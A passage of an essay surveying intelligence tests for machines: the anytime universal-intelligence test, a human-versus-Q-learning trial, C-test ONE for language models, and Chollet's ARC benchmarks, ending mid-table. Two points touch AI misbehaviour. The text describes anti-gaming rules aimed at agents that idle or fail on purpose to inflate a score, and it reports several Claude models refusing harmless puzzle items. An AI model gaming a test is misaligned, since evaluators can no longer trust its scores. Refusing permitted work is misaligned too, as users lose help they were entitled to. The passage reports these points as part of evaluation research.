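At level 10, an average reward of 0.8 raises the level to 14, and an average of −0.4 lowers it to 8. The agent never meets the same environment twice, so it can't succeed by memorising one.

Universal intelligence also ignores the agent's speed. The anytime test starts by allowing one microsecond for an environment and multiplies the allowance by 1.5 after each round. A person can do nothing in the early rounds, but they pass quickly. After 35 increases the allowance is about one and a half seconds, and the test has lasted only about three seconds. A fast program may have been earning rewards for most of those rounds, so speed affects the score, but it matters less the longer the test runs.

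Because the test is timed, an agent could cheat by making one random move and, if it earned a reward, doing nothing more to keep its perfect average. To prevent this, the test ignores more of an agent's latest moves the longer the agent stays idle. If an agent makes 20 moves in the first half of the allotted time and then stops, only the first 10 count. An agent might also deliberately fail by a tiny margin to get back to easy environments. The rule for changing levels prevents this because a tiny loss lowers the level only slightly, and a big drop requires big losses, which count towards the score.

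Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe a version that counts steps instead of seconds. If an agent does badly on the timed version and well on the untimed one, it is probably slow but capable.

The final score is the agent's average reward over all the environments it has met, not the level it reached. This is a weakness because an agent's gains and losses must roughly cancel out if its level settles, so two agents that settle at very different levels could have similar scores. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expected the level to keep rising for any agent that can learn, because very complex environments contain simple patterns that such an agent can exploit. They did not prove this, and they treated the level only as extra information about how the test had gone.

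### Twenty people and Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues ran the first trial with people. They kept the balanced, reward-sensitive environments but left out the adaptive levels and the timing.

Each exercise takes place on a small set of cells. From any cell, the player can stay put or use an available move to reach another. Two objects called Good and Evil also travel around the cells. Both repeat the same randomly generated sequence of moves, starting from random positions. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits, and Evil leaves negative ones. A reward lasted for only one step, according to Insa Cabrera's (2011) master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, which gives a fuller account of the trial. A player had to be in the same cell as Good to earn anything, so doing well meant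 predicting Good's next move.

The twenty participants were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged between 20 and 50. Each did seven exercises, starting with 3 cells and 20 steps and ending with 9 cells and 80 steps, for a total of 350 steps. The cells appeared on a screen as coloured squares. The player, Good and Evil appeared as neutral symbols, because a skull for Evil would have revealed its role. A green circle with an upward arrow meant a positive reward, and a red one with a downward arrow meant a negative reward. The instructions told people to collect as many positive rewards as they could and not to hurry, but did not explain how Good and Evil worked.

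Q-learning took the same twenty tests separately. It keeps a table with a number for every action *a* in every situation *s*, which here means every arrangement of the player, Good and Evil. The number, Q(s, a), estimates how much reward will follow. After each step, the algorithm adjusts the number for the action it has just taken:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · (best Q in the next situation) − Q(s, a)]

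Here r is the reward, α controls how far one experience shifts the estimate, and γ sets the weight of later rewards. The trial used α = 0.05 and γ = 0.35. With this γ, a reward three steps away counts for about 4 percent of an immediate one, so the algorithm hardly plans ahead. It also doesn't represent objects or repeating patterns.

Q-learning earned an average reward of 0.259 per step and people earned 0.237, on a scale from −1 to 1 where random play would be expected to average zero. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear about half the time. The published figures imply a 95 percent margin of about 0.07 either way on the difference, so the true result could range from a human lead of 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of 0.09. A larger sample might have found a small difference, but the data rule out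 a large human lead on these exercises.

### Did complexity predict the scores?

The number of cells made no significant difference to either group's rewards. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also estimated the complexity of each exercise by compressing the sequence of moves that Good and Evil followed and measuring the length of the result. By this measure, more complex exercises did yield lower rewards. These are the correlations between complexity and reward:

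| Cells | Steps | People | Q-learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 20 | −0.474 | −0.612 |
| 4 | 30 | −0.134 | −0.538 |
| 5 | 40 | −0.367 | −0.526 |
| 6 | 50 | −0.515 | −0.403 |
| 7 | 60 | −0.282 | −0.442 |
| 8 | 70 | −0.189 | −0.387 |
| 9 | 80 | −0.146 | −0.465 |
| All exercises | | −0.257 | −0.444 |

All of Q-learning's correlations were statistically significant, but for people only the overall correlation and those for 3 and 6 cells were significant. Complexity accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in Q-learning's rewards and 7 percent of the variation in people's.

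This is the trial's most encouraging result for the theory, because a number calculated without reference to any test-taker gave some indication of how hard an exercise would be for two very different kinds of agent. The indication is weak for people, perhaps partly because of the compression program. It turned one sequence of about 25 moves into 19 bytes, although a simple code for three possible moves would need only about 5. With sequences this short, the compressed length probably reflects the program's overhead as much as the pattern.

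### Why people did no better

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues assumed that people are far more intelligent than Q-learning and looked for reasons why the test had not detected the difference.

The researchers tuned Q-learning over four billion steps before the trial, while the people had no practice. To choose α and γ, they tried 400 combinations on randomly generated environments, running each combination for 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps. The trial's sessions were much shorter, at 20 to 80 steps, so the chosen settings may not have been the best ones for it.

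The people also had to work out the rules during the test. In a questionnaire afterwards, most said they had not understood how the exercises worked until about halfway through, and that the colours of the cells had distracted them. A companion study, *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011), included a program that moves to Good's cell whenever Good is next to it, and otherwise moves at random while avoiding Evil. This program learns nothing, but its programmers had specified which object was Good. It averaged close to 0.5 in an eight-cell environment, about twice what people earned in the trial. The environments differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people who knew the rules could have done much better with very little thought.

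Discovering the rules is arguably what a test of general intelligence should measure, but Q-learning didn't need to do it. Like the people, it started without the rules, but its table works regardless of what the symbols mean. People spent their early exercises looking for an explanation, and with only 90 steps in the first three exercises, they had little time to benefit from finding one.

The researchers cleared Q-learning's table before each exercise, but people could carry over what they had learned about Good and Evil, which probably helped them. The exercises also grew larger as people gained experience, so practice may have made up for the added difficulty. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest that this may explain why complexity predicted people's rewards less well.

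People would not necessarily have outscored Q-learning with more steps. Q-learning improves slowly over thousands of steps, and people already found the longest patterns very hard. In the companion study's eight-cell environment, Q-learning eventually averaged about 0.625 over 10,000 steps.

The exercises may be the main problem. A random generator produced the moves of Good and Evil, so there was no reasoning behind them for a player to work out. A player could notice that the moves repeated and memorise them, which is tedious for a person but easy for an algorithm that stores them in a table. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* gives a similar explanation, that algorithms are well suited to simple random patterns. Participants also could not use what they knew about the world, and Good and Evil did not respond to anything the player did.

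Insa-Cabrera and colleagues attribute this to the universal distribution, which gives simpler environments more weight. It makes very simple patterns likely, and they argue that it leaves almost no chance of rich interaction even in the more complex environments. Their explanation is plausible, but the trial couldn't test it properly because the researchers were not strictly sampling from that distribution. They fixed the board sizes in advance and generated the moves without a universal programming language.

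They concluded that a test can work for people and for machines separately without placing them on one scale. They drew the same conclusion from Sanghi and Dowe's program, which got average scores on human IQ tests. The thesis states that the test in its current form fails as a measure of universal intelligence.

The tie does not contradict Legg and Hutter's theory, because they had allowed for such an outcome. The test may have measured roughly what their definition describes, while the definition leaves out much of what we value in human intelligence. The researchers could call the tie a failure only by relying on their own judgement that people are more intelligent. That judgement is reasonable, but a universal test was supposed to make it unnecessary.

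### Adding other agents

The researchers wanted new environments in which agents could build on earlier knowledge and deal with other agents. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had already noted that any intelligent animal evolved among competitors, predators and members of its own species. A randomly generated environment almost certainly contains no intelligent beings, so testers who want them there have to add them.

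The choice of these other agents affects the score. Beating a weak opponent at chess shows less than beating a strong one, so a tester needs to know how intelligent the other agents are before using them to measure anyone. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) discusses a proposed solution, the Darwin-Wallace distribution. It starts with randomly generated agents, most of them very simple, and lets them interact in random environments. Agents that receive low rewards are more likely to be replaced. Over many generations the survivors should become more capable, which makes the environment more demanding for a newcomer.

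Running this process in full would take an enormous amount of computing, so the 2012 study put ready-made algorithms together on nine-cell boards. The six agents were a random one, the program that follows Good, an "oracle" that could see where Good would go next, Q-learning, and two of its relatives, SARSA and QV-learning. Agents that landed on the same cell split the reward.

On their own, the three learning algorithms came close to the follower's score of about 0.5 after 10,000 steps. With all six agents on the board, they did no better than the random agent. They still averaged less than 0.02 when the researchers removed the oracle and the follower, so their low scores were not simply due to those two agents taking all the rewards. After the researchers also removed the random agent and allowed 100,000 steps, Q-learning and SARSA got close to 0.2, and QV-learning reached about 0.1.

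The cause was the size of their tables. On a nine-cell board, there are at most 9 × 9 × 8 = 648 ways to place one player, Good and Evil, since Good and Evil can't share a cell. Each additional agent multiplies this by up to nine, so five more can raise it to about 38 million. Q-learning treats every arrangement as a new situation, even if only a harmless random agent has moved by one cell.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggested repeating the human trial with other agents in the environment. They guessed that people would still cope while the learning algorithms' performance collapsed, and that this would reveal the real difference between them. They are probably right about the collapse, but a random agent has no mind to understand, so coping with one requires ignoring distractions, not social intelligence. An algorithm that tracked only Good and Evil would cope just as well with no more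 understanding of other agents than Q-learning has.

Adding agents also undoes one of the anytime test's corrections, the use of balanced environments. The better agents take most of the positive rewards, which leaves a random agent with an average slightly below zero. A score then depends on which other agents are present, so it is partly relative again, like an IQ.

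## The C-test and its 2026 version for language models

A test score doesn't have to depend on who else takes the test if the tester can calculate in advance how hard each item is. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published such a test in 1998. Their C-test (the C stood for comprehension) consists of letter series like those in IQ tests, each with a calculated difficulty. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) adapts the C-test to language models and includes items that even the strongest models tested mostly fail.

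### Difficulty as the cost of a search

The calculation uses Levin's Kt, which the anytime test adapted to penalise slow environments. For every program that prints a given series, the tester adds the program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time. Kt is the lowest total:

Kt(x) = min [ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p)]

Here x is the series, ℓ(p) is the length of program p, and τ(p) is the number of steps it runs. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a total of 20 + 10 = 30 bits. A 15-bit program that runs for about a million steps has a total of about 15 + 20 = 35 bits, so the value comes from the longer but faster program.

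Adding these two quantities makes sense because of a search method that the computer scientist Leonid Levin described in 1973. The search tries all programs in rounds, and in round k it gives each program of length ℓ a total of 2^(k−ℓ) steps. The 20-bit program gets its 1,024 steps in round 30. No program may begin with another complete program, so round k takes at most 2^k steps overall. Round 30 therefore takes at most about a billion steps, and all the earlier rounds together at most another billion. The search finds the rule of a series with a Kt of 30 bits within about 2^30 steps, and each extra bit doubles the work.

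The tester can know this before any person or machine attempts the series. Kt is also computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, because a program that lists the series gives an upper limit, and only a finite number of programs, each running for a limited time, could give a lower value.

*C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) points out another advantage of series. The rule that generates a series is also what the test-taker has to find, so the task and its solution are equally complex. In an interactive environment, the two complexities can differ greatly. For environments, the paper proposes defining difficulty as the length of the shortest agent that does well enough. An agent 80 bits long then can't succeed at any task with a difficulty above 80, because its success would prove that the difficulty was 80 or less. Since every agent's successes stop at some difficulty, a tester can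 add them up without the steep weights of universal intelligence. This guarantee means little for a language model, though, because a model with 14 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, is 56 billion bits long.

### Letter series with one defensible answer

The original C-test took its series from short programs in a very small programming language. Three of them are:

- a, d, g, j, ... (difficulty 9, next letter m)
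- a, a, z, c, y, e, x, ... (difficulty 12, next letter g)
- c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, ... (difficulty 14, next letter d)

The first moves forward three letters at a time. The second alternates between a series that runs backwards from a (a, z, y, x) and one that moves forward two letters at a time (a, c, e, g).

Any series can be continued in endless ways, as the formula that continued 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58 showed. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado included only "unquestionable" items. An item is unquestionable if no program of about the same length as the best one prints the same opening and then continues differently. The formula for 58 doesn't disqualify 2, 4, 6, 8 because it is much longer than "add 2".

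The series a, b, b, c, c fails because two rules of about equal length continue it differently. If the first letter is written once, the second twice and the third three times, the next letter is c. If a is written once and every later letter twice, the next letter is d. A tester who accepted only one of these answers would be rewarding luck. The series a, b, c, a passes because every short program that prints it continues with b.

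To get a total score, the tester chooses an exponent e, multiplies the share of correct answers at each difficulty h by h^e, and adds up the results. Suppose Ann gets 90 percent right at difficulty 9 and 20 percent at difficulty 14, while Ben gets 60 and 40. With e = 0, all difficulties count equally, and Ann leads 1.1 to 1.0. With e = 1, Ben leads 11.0 to 10.9. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, thinks hard problems should count at least as much as easy ones, whereas universal intelligence gives easy ones more weight.

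People did worse on series with a higher calculated difficulty, and those who did well on the test also tended to do well on an IQ test. But Hernández-Orallo calls these results preliminary and doesn't give the size of either correlation in his two later accounts. He also describes success in both accounts as very low from difficulty 8 upwards, which is hard to reconcile with a series as easy as a, d, g, j having a difficulty of 9.

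The original items are too easy for machines. A difficulty of 14, taken at face value, means a search of about 16,000 steps, which a computer can finish almost instantly. The tiny programming language also has almost no built-in knowledge, so a list of the planets would be nearly as complex in it as a list of random letters.

### A language model as the reference machine

In the 2026 version, which Hernández-Orallo named C-test ONE, a language model replaces the tiny computer. A program is now a prompt in ordinary English, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The main results come from Qwen3-14B, an openly available model with 14 billion parameters that can run on a single modest graphics card.

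Hernández-Orallo measures the complexity of a prompt by how hard its tokens are for a language model to predict. Length in words would be a poor measure because some words are much easier to predict than others. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and each token in the prompt adds −log₂ of its probability to the total, in bits. A token with a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits and one with a probability of 1/1,024 adds 10, so a prompt made of those two tokens has a complexity of 13 bits. Familiar phrases add fewer bits than unusual ones.

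The number of tokens the model writes, including its reasoning and answer, replaces running time. As before, the measure adds the logarithm of this number to the value assigned to the prompt.

The model is also given the visible part of the series before the prompt, so the prompt only has to supply information that the series lacks. If Qwen3-14B can continue a series without help, the prompt is empty and adds nothing to the difficulty. For example, the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 has a difficulty of about 9 bits, all from roughly 500 tokens of working.

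### How a weak model certifies hard items

Following a rule is usually much easier than inferring it from its results, so a model that has the rule can check the answer to a problem it could not have solved.

A second model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, writes the rules. It receives a theme, a number of facts to draw on and a number of operations to apply. For this item the theme was Michelin stars, and the model wrote a rule that alternates between star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week. The series begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday", and its first 13 terms include only four of the five basic tastes.

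Gemini then runs the rule several times in fresh sessions. If the results don't agree, the rule is too vague and the item fails.

The next check is whether the item is unquestionable. Gemini looks for shorter wordings of the rule and writes up to six rival rules that match the visible terms, then diverge. The software adds some crude rivals, such as repeating the visible terms forever. Each rule's length is measured in bits, using probabilities from Qwen3-14B. The shortest correct wording was 131.5 bits, and any rival within 20.6 bits of that would make the item fail. This margin is the length of the shortest exception clause, so a tester can ignore rivals of the form "the same rule, except for the next term". With five visible terms, the rule that repeats them forever was 138.9 bits, so five terms were too few. With 13 terms, the shortest rival was 165 bits, and the item passed.

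Finally, Qwen3-14B has to certify the item by producing the next 20 terms from the 13 given, with or without a hint. Without a hint, it went back to "sweet" after the fourth taste, and the hint "basic tastes" didn't help. With "5 basic tastes", it included umami and got all 20 terms right. That hint contributes 31.6 bits and the 1,184 tokens of working add 10.2, so the item's difficulty is 41.8 bits.

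The models taking the test see only the 13 terms and must give the next five without a mistake. Twelve models made three attempts each at this item, and 14 of the 36 were correct. The most common wrong answer also went back to "sweet".

A harder item, at 201 bits, begins hydrogen, helium, lithium, beryllium, carbon. (Each term is written as a chemical symbol followed by decorative text.) The sequence follows the periodic table until it skips boron. The rule keeps two numbers, which start at 1 and 3. At each step it prints the element whose atomic number is the smaller of the two, then doubles that number, returning to the start of the table after element 118. Every short hint failed, and Qwen3-14B could certify the item only with the full algorithm and more than 10,000 tokens of working. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the doubling on every attempt but missed the second number. Only Claude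 Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were right on most of their attempts.

Hernández-Orallo estimates that producing 100 valid items takes about five and a half days on one graphics card and about $140 of Gemini use, not counting the cost of running the tested models. That is fast and cheap enough for a tester to replace the questions before they end up in training data.

### Results for twelve models

Of the 151 items that Gemini wrote, 107 gave a consistent series, 71 of those were unquestionable, and Qwen3-14B certified 51. The twelve test-takers ranged from two small open models to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest score. Success fell steadily as difficulty rose:

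| Difficulty in bits | Items | Average success, all twelve models | Average success, six strongest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between difficulty and average success was −0.79, with a 95 percent interval from −0.87 to −0.67. For single models the correlation was weaker, ranging from −0.37 to −0.75, because averaging over twelve models removes a lot of chance variation. The result is still strong, since difficulty measured with a fairly weak model predicted which items much stronger models would fail, without using any of their answers.

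Each model's ability, also in bits, is the difficulty at which a curve fitted to its results passes 50 percent. Ten of the models also appear in Epoch AI's general index, which combines many benchmarks. The two rankings correlated at +0.76, though ten models are too few for a precise estimate. The Pearson correlation between the scores was +0.87, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.97.

GPT-5.6 Sol's curve falls to one-third success at 190 bits, and the hardest certified item is at 380. Hernández-Orallo calls the 190-bit range between them the model's "supra-intelligence window", where the test still has items that the model mostly fails. The window contains only ten items, with only one above 303 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten on a majority of its attempts, so its true success rate there could be anywhere between 3 and 56 percent. The window shows that a weak model can certify items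 that stronger ones fail, but its width is very uncertain.

Some failures had nothing to do with ability. Several Claude models refused many of the items, perhaps because cryptic series resemble attempts to get around safety filters. Hernández-Orallo therefore used versions that pass refused questions to another model. By his estimate, about two-fifths of the replies credited to Claude Fable 5.1 came from another model, so its score doesn't describe Fable 5.1 alone. GPT-5 nano ran out of tokens before answering in about a third of its attempts at the 71 unquestionable items, and these also counted as failures. The refusals were concentrated on the harder items, which could have inflated the main correlation, but it stayed at −0.79 when he left out the Claude models' unanswered attempts.

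Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote, checked and marked the items as well as taking the test, which could have given it an advantage. Its ability was somewhat higher than its place on Epoch AI's index would predict, but the same was true of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no part in making the test. Any advantage was therefore probably small.

### What a bit of difficulty means

The running time, which is Levin's contribution to Kt, made almost no difference here. The hint's size in bits correlated with success at −0.78 on its own. Because Kt counts only the logarithm of the running time, even a million tokens of working would add only 20 bits. The number of characters in the full wording of the rule that took the fewest bits also did fairly well, at −0.70. The result therefore mostly reflects models failing on rules that need a long description, which is a sensible finding but gives little support to Kt in particular.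 Hernández-Orallo keeps the running time for theoretical reasons and expects it to matter more when models work on tasks for much longer.

The models also can't be solving these items by anything like Levin's search. Gemini 3.8 Flash has an ability of 143 bits, and at that level the search would take about 2^143 steps, which no computer could carry out. The model must recognise patterns that let it skip nearly all of the search, so Kt is an upper limit on the effort needed and may be far above the real amount.

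Hernández-Orallo regards bits as a ratio scale, with equal units and a true zero. To check this, he repeated the analysis with Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning as reference models in place of Qwen3-14B. The resulting abilities were nearly proportional to the original ones. Those based on Qwen3-8B, for example, were about 1.46 times those based on Qwen3-14B, much as lengths in feet are a fixed multiple of lengths in metres. This is decent evidence that the scales share a zero, but it doesn't show that going from 120 to 140 bits is as large an improvement as going from 20 to 40.

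The difficulties are also estimates, and mostly err on the high side. Kt is computable in principle, but nobody can try every English prompt, so a hint that would lower the estimate may have gone untested. Two of the ten items above 190 bits are probably easier than rated. Qwen3-14B could certify them only with prompts that spelled out whole lists, such as the building materials of the three little pigs, and the six strongest models solved both on most attempts.

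The check for rivals can also miss some. One item showed "1 mary, 2 had, 3 a, 4 little, 5 lamb". Its rule repeats those five words, so the official next term is "6 mary", but the models reasonably continued the nursery rhyme. Another item used the last digits of the Fibonacci numbers, but the five terms shown were all below 10, so they looked like the ordinary Fibonacci series. Hernández-Orallo found three such items among the 51 and kept them to avoid selecting items by hand. Without them, the correlation would have been −0.84.

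A more basic problem is that some rules, such as a cipher with a one-word key, are short to state but almost impossible to infer. They have a low Kt, but their output looks random. This test contains none because Qwen3-14B can't run a cipher without outside tools, but a test built with a stronger reference model might include some.

Some of the hardest items are already a little like this. In one, each term combines the name of a snooker ball with a number. The rule for the number multiplies the term's position by the ball's value, squares the result, adds up the digits, adds the position, reverses the digits, and halves the result if it is even. For the fourth ball, worth 4 points, this gives 16, 256, 13, 17 and finally 71. All 36 attempts at this item failed. Showing sixty terms reduced the complexity of the rule by only 12 bits out of 303. A system that could solve it would be extremely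 good at undoing arbitrary arithmetic, which is a narrow conception of superhuman intelligence.

### Culture as knowledge or as contamination

With a language model as the reference machine, items can draw on things people know. For example, a series can combine the months with the chemical elements. The tester can vary how much an item depends on recall and how much on working things out. Psychologists make a similar distinction between crystallised intelligence, which relies on acquired knowledge, and fluid intelligence, which deals with new problems.

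The tradeoff is that C-test ONE is much less universal than the original. Its items are in English and depend heavily on Western culture, so they would be useless for testing a crow and unfair to many people. Hernández-Orallo also didn't test any humans, so the results don't show where people would fall on the scale.

The scores also depend on the reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's do. Hernández-Orallo deals with this by openly choosing one that reflects human language. Rankings of the twelve models barely changed across his three reference models, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, but the difficulty of single items varied much more. In one series, each month's name is reversed, cut to three letters and followed by a number: yra1, yra2, hcr3 and so on. Its difficulty was 50 bits with Qwen3-14B, which needed only the hint "Month names reversed". It was 114 bits with Qwen3-8B and 128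 with Phi-4-reasoning, because both needed the whole rule. Only Qwen3-14B certified any of the ten items above 190 bits, so the top of the scale depends on one model.

Alberto Hernández-Espinosa, Hector Zenil and colleagues made the opposite choice about culture in SuperARC, another 2026 test based on algorithmic complexity. According to Hernández-Orallo, who is hardly neutral because he is the author of the competing test, they use a fixed set of mostly binary sequences of increasing complexity and treat cultural knowledge as contamination to remove. Their main finding is that language models, when asked for the pattern behind a sequence, mostly reply with the equivalent of "print the sequence". Hernández-Orallo objects that the test doesn't require items to be unquestionable, so a sequence may have several good continuations, and that the finding is unsurprising with such narrow material.

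There is a good case for using binary sequences to compare very different minds. Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér (2015), in *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition*, discuss experiments in which scout ants told their nestmates how to reach food in a maze. The directions were sequences of left and right turns, and the ants passed on simple sequences faster than complex ones. Ants could not be tested this way with sequences of months or chemical elements. Gauvrit and colleagues also defend the slogan "compression is comprehension". They argue that a mind must work by compressing what it knows, because a lookup table like the one Ned Block imagined would not fit in the observable universe. They accept that compression alone isn't enough, since a compressed image file has no mind.

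Hernández-Orallo's objection about rival continuations seems right for any test that marks a single answer as correct. It also affects how to read SuperARC's main finding. Few strings can be shortened by much, so "print the sequence" is often the best answer, and it counts as a failure only if a shorter program exists. "Print the sequence" is never the best answer in C-test ONE, because an item can be unquestionable only if its rule is simpler than a list of its terms by at least the margin for an exception.

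## Chollet's measure of learning efficiency and the ARC tests

C-test ONE uses items that make sense to people who know some English and some Western culture, and is not meant to test every kind of mind. François Chollet, then at Google, had already argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that any useful measure must narrow its range in some way like this. He held that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, and that a measure should state its range. He thought the only range we can meaningfully assess for now is the tasks that matter to people.

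### Why the human range

Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to do well at swimming and sit-ups, so a battery of fitness tests would produce a general factor much like *g*. But a high score on that factor wouldn't imply that someone could cope on the surface of Venus. Similarly, *g* summarises performance on tests that people are able to take, and we can infer little from it about tests they can't take.

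He also gives examples of how specialised human thinking is. People can find a nearly shortest route through all of a small number of dots by eye, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the very crude rule of always going to the farthest dot. They are excellent at fitting flat shapes together, much worse with solid ones, and unable to do it in four dimensions.

These examples show that human intelligence is specialised, but not that a universal measure is impossible. Legg and Hutter could reply that their measure would expose these limits. I find Chollet's other point more persuasive, that the value of one range of tasks over another is subjective. Weighting every computable environment by its simplicity is also a choice of range, and few people would choose it if they wanted to know what a system could do for them.

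### Dividing skill by what it cost

Chollet also criticized judging AI by its skill at a single game. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game *Dota 2*, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release. Chollet points out that with unlimited practice data, even a program that looks up the most similar past situation in a table can play any video game well. A developer can also give a program skill by writing the solution into it.

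He therefore defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what it already knew, how much practice it had, and how far the test differed from the practice. In simplified form:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ω · θ · p · GD / (P + E)]

- ω is the value the tester places on the task, which is zero for tasks outside the chosen range.
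- θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough, and p is the chance that the system reaches it. (Chollet's full version adds up the probabilities of all the courses of training that would get it there.)
- P stands for priors, the share of the shortest good solution that the system contains before it starts.
- E stands for experience, the relevant new information that practice offers the system, as a multiple of the solution's length.
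- GD stands for generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution still missing when we have both the starting system and the simplest program that fits the practice examples. Chollet's text calls this the share those two explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner is shown that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it fails if the next point, −0.1, is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one classifies −0.1 correctly. Generalisation difficulty is zero if the simplest rule that fits the practice examples always works in the test.

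Suppose two programs learn the same new game, and the shortest program that plays it well enough is 100 bits long. Both start with 20 of those bits, so P is 0.2. The simplest strategy that fits the practice rounds would leave 50 bits missing, so GD is 0.5. Each practice session contains all 80 bits that the programs lack at the start. The fast learner absorbs them in one session, so its E is 0.8. The slow learner absorbs 20 bits per session and needs four sessions. Chollet counts all the useful bits in each session that the learner doesn't yet have, so the slow learner's total is 80 + 60 + 40 + 20 = 200 bits and its E is 2.

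If we set ω, θ and p to 1, the fast learner scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5 and the slow one 0.5/(0.2 + 2) = 0.23, although they end up playing equally well. A third program, whose developer built in the whole solution, plays just as well but scores zero, because it has nothing left to learn and its GD is therefore zero.

All these lengths are Kolmogorov complexities, so the score depends on the reference machine and nobody can calculate it for a real system. Chollet meant the formula to guide research, not to be the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence can be reduced to it, which seems about right.

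### What an ARC puzzle looks like

The same paper introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). To be fair to people and machines, it assumes only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, the basic expectations that people seem to be born with:

- objects hold together, continue to exist when hidden, and affect each other by touching;
- small numbers of things can be counted, compared, added and subtracted;
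- space has distances, directions, insides and outsides;
- some things are agents that act to reach goals.

Chollet left out words, numerals and learned symbols such as arrows.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second, choosing its height and width. In one puzzle, the answer is the shape that appears most often. In another, a diagonal line has to bounce off a red obstacle. An attempt fails if any cell is wrong, but the original rules allowed three attempts. Chollet published 800 of the 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 private. At least one of three people with high IQs solved each puzzle.

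### The first two versions

In the first ARC competition, in 2020, the best of 913 teams solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests, reviews later results. Making language models larger hardly raised scores. In 2024 a competition entry reached 53.5 percent by continuing to train its model during the test. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, then showed that language models could make real progress too. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize, the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all scored 98.5 percent on this version of the test, now called ARC-AGI-1.

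ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It keeps the format but uses rules with several interacting steps, and people need about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure each puzzle was solvable. Its figure of 100 percent for humans therefore means that people can solve every puzzle in the set, and isn't a typical person's score.

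The winner of the 2025 competition solved 24 percent of tasks at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed scores of 37.6 percent at $2.20 per task and 54 percent at $30. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5 percent in July 2026, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8 percent in November. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, calls GPT-5.6's cost per task negligible. Competition entries, which must run offline, now score nearly as high. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85 percent and that Yi-Chia Chen's winning system solved 91.25 percent.

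### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released on March 25, 2026, replaces puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

A level's score is the human baseline number of actions divided by the number the AI took, with the result squared and capped at 1. The Decoder reported at the launch that the baseline was the second-best result among ten people. If the baseline is 20 actions, an AI that takes 40 scores 0.25, and one that takes 100 scores 0.04. So a model could finish every level and still score only 4 percent if it took five times the baseline number of actions on each.

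That spring's models still did badly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent in a run that cost about $10,000, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 of their attempts. Opus 4.7 identified that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but never inferred that it should aim the container first. GPT-5.5 misidentified a game about key combinations as the arcade game *Breakout*.

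In July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes its model's low score to the harness, the software that shows the model each frame and passes on its moves. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material, its model scored 38.3 percent. OpenAI called this a tripling, so its starting score must have been nearer 13 percent than 7.8, and the new score isn't strictly comparable with the official one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's reply that harnesses built for the test were not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were fair.

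The foundation now uses two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

| Model | Result published (2026) | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
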